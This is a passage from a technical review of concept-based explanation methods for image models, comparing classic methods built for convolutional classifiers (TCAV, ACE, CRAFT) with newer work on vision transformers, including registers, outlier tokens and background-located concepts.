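# Concept-based explanations for large pretrained vision models, compared with those for small convolutional networks

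## How concept explanations were built for convolutional classifiers

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Its methods describe an image model's activations, the numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given image, in terms of concepts. A concept is a visual property that a person could recognise, such as stripes, a wheel, fur or a patch of dirt. For each concept, a method supplies a pattern in the activations.

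Researchers designed the main concept explanation methods between 2017 and 2023 for convolutional networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. Much current work instead starts from a large pretrained model, which has been trained on a very large image collection for general use. Most of these models are vision transformers, such as CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Whether the older methods still work on them depends on exactly what those methods do, so this section describes the methods first.

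### What a heatmap leaves out

Before concept-based explanations, the usual method was the heatmap, which colours each pixel by its influence on the model's output. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a convolutional classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered but doesn't explain what an astronaut has in common with a shovel. CRAFT traced the output mainly to the concepts of dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people wear to clear snow from a driveway.

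People are bad at judging from a heatmap what a classifier relied on. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained four classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how reliably the word matched the class. They then tested the classifiers on photographs without words to find out whether each one depended on the picture or the word. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how much the picture and the word had mattered. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment was small, covering only two of the classifiers and two kinds of heatmap, and Kim and colleagues were introducing a rival method. But they also cite earlier work in which heatmaps from a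 network with random weights looked much like those from the trained one. That is a failure of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how sensible it looks.

### The convolutional classifier

A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image. At every position, each filter computes a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels, and these sums form a spatial map called a channel. Each later layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's channels, so each position covers a wider region of the original image. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

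The last convolutional layers of ResNet50, the network used most in this literature, output 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. The network averages each channel over the grid and passes these averages to a linear layer, which outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. ImageNet, the standard training set, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million photographs.

That last block of activations can be read as 2,048 small pictures, one per channel, each showing where a filter responded, or as 49 vectors of 2,048 entries, one per position. The first methods used the channel pictures, and most later ones moved to something closer to the position vectors.

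### From single channels to factorised activations

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked of each channel whether it already detects something with a name. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for close to 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to object parts and scenes, most of them outlined down to the pixel. For each channel $k$ they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. They enlarged the channel's map to the size of the labelled image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. Then they compared it with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$, summing over the data set:

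$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if it scored above 0.04. That is a low threshold, but they report that the ranking of networks stays the same at other thresholds. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for channels that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the labels written by people.

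Network Dissection tested whether individual channels match concepts better than random directions in a layer's activation space. It replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, and a matching change in the next layer undoes it exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original channels do match concepts better than random directions. But the rotated network classifies exactly as well as the original, so good classification does not require one concept per channel. In practice, many channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

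The method of Kim and colleagues, TCAV, drops the single channel. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" collects some photographs of striped things and some random photographs. The user then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at a chosen layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector $v$. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from that layer up to the logit of class $k$. The sensitivity $s(x)$ of the class to the concept on that image is a directional derivative, and the TCAV score is the share of the class's $N$ images on which it is positive:

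$$s(x)=v\cdot\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big),\qquad \text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of images with } s(x)>0}{N}$$

The score is the fraction of zebra photographs whose zebra logit rises when their activations move slightly towards "striped". It keeps only the sign of the effect, so a concept that raises every zebra logit by a tiny amount gets the maximum score of 1.

Any set of photographs yields some vector $v$, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the test rejected the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. TCAV scores closely matched the right answer on the photographs with words written on them, where that answer was roughly known.

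TCAV can test only the concepts that a person thinks to specify. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that limit with an algorithm called ACE. ACE takes 50 images of one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It pads and resizes every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups the activations into 25 clusters with K-means. It keeps the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and discards clusters that come from only one or a few images. ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores.

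The clusters were coherent. When 30 participants were shown six segments, one of them from a different concept, they found the odd one out 99% of the time, slightly more often than with concepts that people had labelled by hand. The clusters were also informative. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. Removing a class's five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

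Another test pasted segments of the top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still predicted the right class more than 80% of the time. These convolutional classifiers apparently rely a good deal on local texture and little on arrangement, which suits a method that splits images into segments.

ACE has costs. Every segment belongs to exactly one cluster, the discarded segments take an unknown amount of information with them, and the grey padding may itself affect the activations. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced clustering with matrix factorisation. Their method, ICE, stacks the channel vectors from every position of every image of a class into one tall matrix $V$ and approximates it as a product:

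$$V\approx SP,\qquad S\ge 0,\; P\ge 0$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept vector, and $S$ holds the amount of each concept at each position. Reshaping $S$ to match the image gives a map of where each concept occurs. One can also multiply $S$ and $P$, feed the result to the rest of the network and check how often the prediction stays the same, a test that ACE did not allow. If the layer is the last one before the averaging step, everything after it is linear, so each concept has a fixed weight for each class.

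Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), clustering and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA, which also allows negative weights, preserved the network's predictions best, but people found its output hard to interpret. When participants matched a highlighted image region to one of five concepts from ResNet50, they were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. NMF's lead over PCA was significant in all three settings tested, but its lead over clustering was significant in only one. Later papers still tend to classify ICE as a PCA method, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) do in *Archetypal SAE* when they write ACE, ICE and CRAFT as variants of one equation.

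CRAFT, the last of the classic methods, also uses NMF, but on random crops of the images. It averages each crop's activations over positions to get one vector per crop, then factorises these vectors into 25 concepts for a class. It selects images by predicted class rather than true label, because the explanation should also cover the model's mistakes. When a concept looks muddled, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.

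To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their amounts by random factors $M$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, a quantity from sensitivity analysis:

$$S^T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ is the factors of all concepts except $i$. The index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when the other concepts are fixed, so it includes the effects concept $i$ has in combination with others. Finally, the method produces a heatmap for each concept by passing gradients back through the factorisation.

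Fel, Picard and colleagues then tested whether these explanations help people predict a classifier's output. Participants studied a few images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on new images without one. On a task with huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a hidden bias, the CRAFT group scored 1.53 times as well as people who had trained without explanations. The best heatmap method scored 1.34 and ACE 1.15. On a task with leaves, CRAFT scored only slightly higher than heatmaps (1.15 against 1.13). On a task with two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, worse than no explanation, and no other method clearly helped.

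### Four steps

These methods have a common skeleton, and it makes a convenient way to compare them with what came later:

1. Collect activations. Choose the images, the layer, and what counts as one sample.
2. Find concepts, that is, patterns in those activations.
3. Measure their effect on the model's output.
4. Show each concept to a person and give it a name.

| Method | Collect | Find | Measure | Show and name |
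|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | each channel's map | none: every channel is a candidate | none | best-matching label in Broden |
| TCAV | a whole layer, as one long vector | linear classifier on the user's examples | share of images with a positive derivative | the user names the concept beforehand |
| ACE | resized image segments | K-means, then pruning | TCAV score | example segments |
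| ICE | channel vector at each position | NMF | weight in the final linear layer | example images with the region highlighted |
| CRAFT | random crops, averaged over positions | NMF | total Sobol index | example crops and a heatmap per concept |

Network Dissection does not test whether the network uses what a channel detects. ACE, ICE and CRAFT find concepts without labels, so a person has to look at the examples and name each concept.

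### The vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Their model cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, or token, with 768 entries in the "Base" size of the model. The model adds to each token a learned vector that depends on the patch's position. It also puts an extra token, the CLS token, in front of the patch tokens to gather information about the whole image. A classifier computes the class logits from the CLS token alone.

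The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in the Base size. Each layer does two things to the array of tokens $z$:

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z,\qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

LN is a normalisation that rescales each token. MSA is attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. It has several heads (12 per layer in Base) that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes positive weights, summing to one, over all the tokens and returns the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

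Both operations add their result to a running sum called the residual stream. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) describes this stream as the backbone of the model's information flow, with each attention block reading from it and writing back to it. Researchers can now collect activations from more places: the stream itself, the output of an MLP, or a single head.

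Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks in two ways that recur in this report. First, their MLPs usually use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that lets small negative values through. Second, they have no built-in locality, because attention can connect opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter can combine only neighbouring positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that their position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the model has to learn which patches are neighbours.

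### How the large models learn

Vision transformers can be trained in different ways. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs as a classifier, on images with class labels. When trained only on ImageNet, without strong regularisation, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images, it was slightly more accurate than a large ResNet trained on the same data and needed far less computation. This supervised vision transformer is useful for comparison because it has the new architecture and the larger scale but still predicts classes.

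CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. One network turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text. Training pulls the vectors of a true pair together and pushes apart those of mismatched pairs in the same batch. CLIP is trained to pick which caption in the batch goes with an image, while Google's SigLIP is trained to judge separately whether each pair matches. Neither model has a fixed list of classes, though the captions are still a form of human supervision. Comparing an image's vector with the vector for "a photo of a zebra" gives a score for the zebra class.

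Meta's DINO family is also trained without text. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and gives them different crops of the same image. The student learns to match the teacher's output, even when the student gets a small crop and the teacher a large one. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026), which applies such models to street photographs, explains that gradients update the student, while the teacher is a moving average of the student's past weights. DINOv2 adds a second task, in which some patches are hidden from the student and it has to match the teacher's output for them. The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

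DINOv3 is larger still. Its main model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound. Patch tokens are known to lose local detail over a long training run, and the problem gets worse at that scale. *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) counters it with Gram anchoring, an extra loss term that keeps the similarities between the student's patches close to those from an earlier teacher that had lost less local detail. This matters for reading a concept's location from the patch tokens, because how well they keep local detail depends on the training recipe.

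### What the old methods take for granted

The classic methods make five assumptions, each reasonable for ResNet50. DINOv3 differs from ResNet50 in architecture, scale and training objective, so when an assumption fails for DINOv3, it is easy to attribute the failure to the wrong difference.

Network Dissection and ICE both treat the activation at a grid position as evidence about that part of the image. This correspondence is only approximate, because positions in the later layers of a convolutional network cover wide regions. In a vision transformer, any token may hold information from anywhere in the image, and some tokens correspond to no patch. These include CLS and, in newer models, register tokens, which give the model room to store global information. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) notes that nearly all methods for finding concepts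 within an image depend on the link between position and activation that vision transformers break. Attention causes this break, although Gram anchoring shows that training can weaken or strengthen the link.

The second assumption is that activations are never negative, which NMF requires. Kowal and colleagues attribute its failure on transformers to GELU, but the linear layer after the GELU is also a cause. That layer can output numbers of either sign, so a vision transformer's residual stream would contain negative values even if the model used ReLU. The problem also affects modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, which uses GELU too.

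Third, ranking concepts by their effect works only if removing one changes the output. Kowal and colleagues found that masking a single concept in the attention layers of a video transformer had little effect, because the heads are redundant. They had to mask many randomly chosen concepts at once and average the results over thousands of trials. The architecture is again the likely cause, though they did not test a convolutional network of equal size and training.

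The fourth assumption is that the model has a class output to explain. TCAV differentiates a class logit, while ACE and CRAFT begin by selecting images of one class. A supervised vision transformer meets this condition as well as ResNet50 does, and CLIP partly meets it, because classes can be specified through text. DINOv2 and DINOv3 output only vectors because they were trained without labels, not because of attention or scale. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) add outputs using linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the frozen model's activations, with separate probes for recognising objects, outlining them and estimating depth. A concept's importance then depends on both the model and the probe, so the ranking of concepts changes with the task.

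The last difference is the number of concepts. CRAFT finds 25 per class, while Fel, Wang and colleagues find 32,000 in total in DINOv2. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns many concept vectors and uses only a few for each token. Much of the difference comes from counting per class, since 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make 25,000, with many duplicates. Without classes there is no natural way to divide the task, so one dictionary has to cover everything. The DINOv2 model is also only Base size, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues put at 86 million parameters for the original design. If scale matters here, it is more likely the scale and variety of the training images than the size of the network.

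Separating the causes requires pairs of models that differ in only one respect. In 2017, Bau and colleagues isolated the training objective by comparing AlexNets trained on labels with AlexNets trained on label-free tasks, such as colouring grey photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles. The label-free networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. This result may not carry over to DINOv3, because those tasks were crude compared with DINOv3's and channels that detect something absent from Broden were not counted.

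The DINOv3 family includes two models of similar size that can be used to compare architectures: a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Both were trained to imitate the family's 7-billion-parameter transformer. If a concept method works on the ConvNeXt but fails on the vision transformer, the transformer architecture is the problem. The reverse inference is weaker, because the ConvNeXt may have inherited some traits of the transformer it was trained to imitate.

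## Reading concepts from tokens instead of channel maps

To collect activations from ResNet50, a researcher mostly just has to choose a layer. The last layer gives 49 vectors, each corresponding to a known part of the image. A vision transformer offers many more options. The Base-size DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues studied has 261 tokens per image: 256 for patches, one CLS token and four registers. The model updates every token in each of its 12 layers, and each layer has several places where a researcher can record them.

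*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method designed for convolutional networks, to vision transformers. Most of the papers did not fully explain how they had adapted it, even though the choice of where to read from the model can change the heatmap substantially. Concept methods face the same choice.

### How attention moves content away from its position

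Unlike a convolutional filter, attention can draw on the whole image at once, with weights that change from picture to picture. Write $v_j^{(h)}$ for the vector that head $h$ derives from token $j$, $a_{ij}^{(h)}$ for the weight it has in the update of token $i$, and $W_h$ for the head's output matrix. Leaving out normalisation, the attention step turns token $z_i$ into

$$z_i' = z_i+\sum_h W_h\sum_j a_{ij}^{(h)}v_j^{(h)},\qquad a_{ij}^{(h)}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j a_{ij}^{(h)}=1$$

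The first term is what the token already held. The rest mixes content from the whole image, in proportions that depend on the image. After one layer, the token for a patch of sky can contain some information about the dog below it. After 12 layers, the token's position in the grid only weakly indicates where its content came from.

The first term does preserve some of the link. Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover each token's grid position in DINOv2. The decoders were almost perfect in the early layers, but their accuracy fell sharply after layer 8, and by the final layer the directions that encode position had shrunk to a two-dimensional plane. A plane can still encode a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so rough position may well survive.

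The final patch tokens of the largest DINOv2 model retain fairly precise information about their position. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, ran a similar test on the final tokens of several models. In the largest DINOv2, the test recovered the exact position of ordinary patch tokens 45% of the time, with an average error of 0.67 patches, compared with 14 for always guessing the centre. In the Base-size OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, it recovered the exact position 7% of the time, with an average error of 3.9 patches, compared with 5.4 for guessing the centre. They attribute the difference to DINOv2's second training task, in which some patches are hidden. That is plausible, since even the smallest DINOv2 did far better than OpenCLIP, but the two families also differ in their training images.

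### Where to read

Each place gives a different view of the model:

| What to read | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens | a rough location for each concept | that some of the content came from other patches |
| CLS token | what the model gathers about the whole image | location |
| Register tokens | global properties of the image | location; many models have no registers |
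| Attention weights | which tokens exchange information | what the information is |
| One head's output | what that head adds to each token | contributions from other heads and earlier layers |
| MLP output | what one layer's MLP adds to each token | what the token already held |
| Residual stream | everything that later layers can use | which layer or head supplied it |

Software for Grad-CAM commonly reads the tokens just after the first normalisation in a layer, before that layer's attention step. From the second layer on, these tokens already contain information from other patches, mixed in by earlier attention steps. Wall and colleagues describe the tokens as free of context from other patches, which is true only in the first layer.

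Researchers can drop the CLS and register tokens and arrange the remaining patch tokens in a grid that looks just like a channel map from a convolutional network. Wall and colleagues warn that this arrangement is only for display. It is not evidence that the model stores its content in that layout.

### What changes from layer to layer

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of token. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled individual neurons, meaning single entries of the MLP output, in every layer of four vision transformers. All four share an architecture with 12 layers of 768 neurons, but one was pretrained on class labels, one on captions (CLIP), one with DINOv2's method, and one by reconstructing hidden image regions (a masked autoencoder, or MAE). Dorszewski and colleagues used an automatic method to find each neuron's best match among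 20,000 common English words, and kept only the neurons whose match was better than their layer's average, a little over 300 per layer.

In all four models, the concepts became more complex in later layers. Colours dominated the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated later. The early layers had fewer than 100 distinct labels because many neurons shared the same label. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of the label-trained model were labelled "green". The late layers had about twice as many distinct labels. ResNet50 showed the same progression, with somewhat more texture in its middle layers.

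The progression therefore doesn't depend on convolution, which forces early layers to work with small regions. The mix of concepts did vary with pretraining. About a quarter of CLIP's labelled neurons in the late layers had labels for activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions mention what people are doing. Almost half of the MAE's labelled neurons in the middle layers had labels for textures and materials. After further training on a narrow task with images of blood cells, the models had more neurons for colours and textures and fewer for objects and animals.

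These labels describe whole images, so they can't show whether an "elephant" neuron fires on the elephant. They also cover only neurons that make sense on their own. Still, together with the position results, they suggest a trade-off, at least in DINOv2, where the late layers are richest in object concepts but exact position has become hard to recover.

### Concepts that belong to one kind of token

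Fel and colleagues found their 32,000 concepts by training one sparse autoencoder on all 261 tokens together, so they could check afterwards which tokens each concept fires on. To get each concept's footprint, they averaged its activation at each token over 1.4 million images, then computed the footprint's entropy. Most concepts had high entropy, which means they fire fairly evenly across the tokens rather than on only a few.

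Only one concept fired exclusively on the CLS token, and it did so on every image. Fel and colleagues suspect that it reflects the learned position vector that the model adds to that token. Each token uses about eight concepts at a time, so the rest of the CLS token's content must come from concepts that other tokens also use.

Hundreds of concepts fired only on registers. The examples Fel and colleagues show concern the whole image: lighting, motion blur, rippling reflections from water, wide-angle distortion, shallow focus, and artistic style. A study that reads only patch tokens would miss all of these concepts. For example, if a classifier had learned a misleading pattern from blurred training photographs, the clearest sign might be in the registers.

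Three further concepts, which fired weakly across the entire data set, encode whether a token lies at the left, right or bottom of the image. On a heatmap, such a concept can look like a detector of floors or lawns. The linear representation hypothesis is that activations are sparse sums of many nearly independent directions. Fel and colleagues see these concepts as a departure from it because a concept that is always active isn't sparse.

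### Outlier tokens and registers

Registers are empty tokens added to vision transformers to correct a fault in earlier models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reported that about 2% of the patch tokens in large transformers have a far greater norm (vector length) than the rest. These outliers tend to lie in uniform background. The paper proposed that the model reuses these patches to store global information, and that giving it a few registers to store it in instead would free the patches.

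Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the main findings on the largest DINOv2. Its outlier tokens predicted their own position correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary tokens. But a classifier given a single outlier token identified the image's class correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary patch token and 82% for the CLS token. A concept that activates on these outlier tokens would look like a detector of blank sky, although it may encode the subject of the photograph.

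Other parts of the original account did not generalise. Darcet and colleagues had tied outliers to models of more than 300 million parameters, but the Base-size OpenCLIP has about as many outliers as a much larger version, or more, and the smallest DINOv2 has none. Bright spots in an attention map also do not always mark high-norm tokens. In the Large DINOv2, the attention maps have spots where the norms look normal. The pattern also changes in transformers with a different layout. In PVT, which shrinks its grid from stage to stage, classification was less accurate with outliers than with ordinary tokens (64% against 69%). It is still unclear what causes outliers.

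Registers clean up the attention maps, and DINOv2 models that have them classify slightly better at all four sizes. Retraining a large model just to add them would be expensive, but they can be added without retraining. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes "register neurons", a small set of channels whose large activations concentrate on the outlier tokens. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2025 that one can append an empty token to a trained model and redirect those activations to it. *YARD* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations in models that describe images, uses such tokens because they keep the gist of an image and lose the local detail.

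Removing the high norms doesn't solve the underlying problem, though. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch token most similar to the CLS token lay inside the hand-drawn box around the object. In a transformer trained on class labels, it did in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 39.8% and 37.6%. For the original DINO transformer, which has no high-norm tokens, the figure was still only 45.3%. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a late symptom of the model spreading information about the object into the background.

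Studies also disagree somewhat about what information outlier tokens hold. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on registers and on the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norm, at layer 8 of the Small DINOv2. They found that register concepts related more to high-level content, and outlier concepts more to texture and background. Deleting the five most active register concepts cut the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for outlier concepts.

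This is weak evidence against the global-storage account. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in the Small DINOv2's final layer, so the top 2.37% may be fairly ordinary patches. Deleting the five *least* active register concepts caused almost as large a drop (47%), so little can be inferred from the drop about the particular concepts deleted. Varma and colleagues attribute it to a general breakdown. Replacing one register with its average value barely mattered, but replacing a second cut the similarity by about half.

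### "Elsewhere" concepts

Ordinary patch tokens can also be misleading. Fel and colleagues ranked DINOv2's concepts by their importance for ImageNet classes, and for many classes the top few included what they call an "Elsewhere" concept, which fires almost everywhere except on the object. One of these is among the three most important concepts for the class "rabbit", and it shows how two maps of a single concept can differ.

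The easy map to make is a token map, which colours each of DINOv2's 256 image patches by how much of the concept its token contains. For a photograph of a rabbit, the map is bright around the rabbit and dark on the rabbit itself. Since the concept matters a great deal for the label "rabbit", the classifier seems to recognise rabbits by their surroundings, a shortcut similar to the dirt that CRAFT found behind the label "shovel".

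A masking map asks which parts of the photograph the concept needs. Fel and colleagues used a method called RISE, which hides random parts of the image, runs the model again and records the concept's activation. They did this 8,000 times per map. If $m$ is a random mask and $f$ gives the concept's activation, the value for pixel $i$ is the average over the runs that left this pixel visible:

$$\Gamma_i=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot m)\mid m_i=1\big]$$

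If the concept depends on the rabbit, its average activation will be high across runs in which the rabbit's pixels stayed visible, while any one bit of background will make little difference. The masking map does highlight the rabbit, and the concept disappears when the rabbit is removed, even though it fires on background tokens. A real background detector could have the same token map, but its masking map would highlight the background.

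Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as a kind of logical statement that the object is present, but not at this location. They point out that DINOv2's classifier uses the average of all patch tokens alongside the CLS token, so evidence in any token can contribute, and spreading it out could help when the object is partly hidden. A simpler description is that attention copies the information that the picture contains a rabbit into the background tokens. The maps alone can't distinguish between these interpretations.

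The published maps cover only a few classes, but Shi and colleagues report measurements that support the same conclusion for a transformer trained on labels. They ranked the patches of each image by similarity to the CLS token, which the model uses as a summary of the image, and hid the top-ranked half. Accuracy did not fall, and for some amounts of masking it rose slightly. Hiding the lowest-ranked patches instead made accuracy drop sharply.

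### Information scope

A concept labeled "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to a bit of fur. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) proposes a way to score concepts on this kind of problem. It uses a small shift to estimate a concept's information scope, which is the extent of the image from which the concept gathers evidence.

The test takes two crops of the same photograph, one displaced by a single patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels. Only their positions in the grid and a thin strip at the edges differ. A detector of fur should fire on the same fur both times. Ro and colleagues record concept $j$'s activation over the shared patches in each crop, scale both maps to sum to one, and compute the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least total movement that turns one map into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score averages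 this over the $K=5$ images on which the concept is strongest, divided by the diagonal $D$ of the shared grid:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{K\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

In three CLIP models, most concepts had low scores, but between 15% and 32% formed a separate high-scoring group. The high-scoring concepts activate mainly on outlier tokens. In one of the Large models, their average activation was 172 on outliers and under 3 on other tokens. Shifting the crop by one patch often moved the outliers to quite different places, so an outlier's location is very weak evidence of what the patch underneath contains.

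The two groups also contribute differently to performance. Ro and colleagues subtracted each group from the patch tokens of the same Large model and trained linear probes on what remained. On a benchmark for outlining objects, where higher is better, the probe scored 26.7 with all concepts, 26.4 without the high-scoring ones and 13.9 without the low-scoring ones. The classification results were less consistent. Removing the high-scoring concepts slightly improved accuracy in all three models. Removing the low-scoring concepts reduced accuracy in two models but raised it from 80.7% to 82.9% in the third, which takes larger images.

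The score measures whether a concept keeps firing in the same place, which can differ from where its evidence lies. An "Elsewhere" concept would probably get a low score and count as local, because a one-patch shift leaves the rabbit in the picture and the concept would keep firing on the same background. Only masking would reveal that the concept depends on the rabbit.

### Architecture or training

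To test whether the transformer architecture causes the problem, Shi and colleagues ran their box test on convolutional networks and transformers trained with the same kind of supervision. The convolutional networks' most representative position lay on the object more often in every pair: 68.4% against 42.7% with class labels, 71.1% against 45.3% with DINO's method, and 53.9% against 39.8% with captions. The comparison slightly favours the convolutional networks because they have no CLS token. Shi and colleagues used the average of all positions instead, and positions with strong activations resemble that average almost by construction.

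In a cleaner experiment, Shi and colleagues changed only the reach of attention, training a small transformer whose tokens could exchange information only within a small window. Its score on the box test rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, while its classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Unrestricted attention does seem to let object information spread into the background, and the model classifies better as a result.

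But training has a large say in what the maps look like. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, studied patch decoding, in which one feeds a patch token to the classification head as if it were the CLS token and reads off the score for, say, "elephant". For CLIP, the score is the similarity between the patch token and the text "a photo of an elephant". They measured the share of images on which the object's patches score higher, on average, than the background:

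$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}}>S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

Of 25 classifiers, 17 scored above 90%. Every model trained on captions scored below 23%, and most scored below 10%, so in a typical CLIP model the background usually matches the word "elephant" better than the elephant does. The training loss doesn't fully explain this. Schaffer and colleagues trained a model with SigLIP's loss on an architecture that OpenCLIP also uses, and it scored 22.5%, which is higher than the other caption-trained models but still means the background usually matched better.

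The high scores for classifiers are compatible with the finding by Shi and colleagues that even a transformer trained on labels favours the background. The scores compare averages over all patches, using the weights for the correct class, while Shi and colleagues looked at the single patch most similar to the CLS token. A map can be brighter on the object on average and still peak in the background.

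The exceptions among the classifiers are the best evidence that architecture alone doesn't determine the score. Two transformers with the same architecture, both trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 98.7% and 6.4%, although both classify more than 90% of the test images correctly. The main known difference is that the low-scoring model's developers used sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

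Pretraining without labels is not the cause either, since the Small and Base DINOv2 models scored above 94%, though their classification heads learned from labels. Size has no consistent effect. In the DeiT family of classifiers, the Small model scored 1.4% and the Base model 92.2%, whereas in DINOv2 the Large model did worst, at 63.5% without registers and 41.1% with them. More training data and longer training tended to make OpenCLIP models more inverted, but all 29 models in that comparison were inverted.

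Schaffer and colleagues also prove that good performance doesn't require a sensible map. They constructed a one-layer transformer for a simple task in which one position holds an object and the rest hold noise. A number $\alpha$ scales what attention copies between tokens, and the other weights compensate so that the output is optimal and identical for every permitted $\alpha$. On average, the object's patch scores higher than the background when $\alpha$ is positive and lower when $\alpha$ is $-1$ or less. The difference approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows very large in either direction. The training loss is the same in all these cases, so minimising it doesn't determine which map the model produces.

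Something else in training must determine where the maps point, and it can be chance. In experiments with small synthetic images, Schaffer and colleagues varied only the random seed and kept the architecture, data and loss fixed. The models' maps pointed to the object in some runs and away from it in others.

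## Finding concepts when activations can be negative

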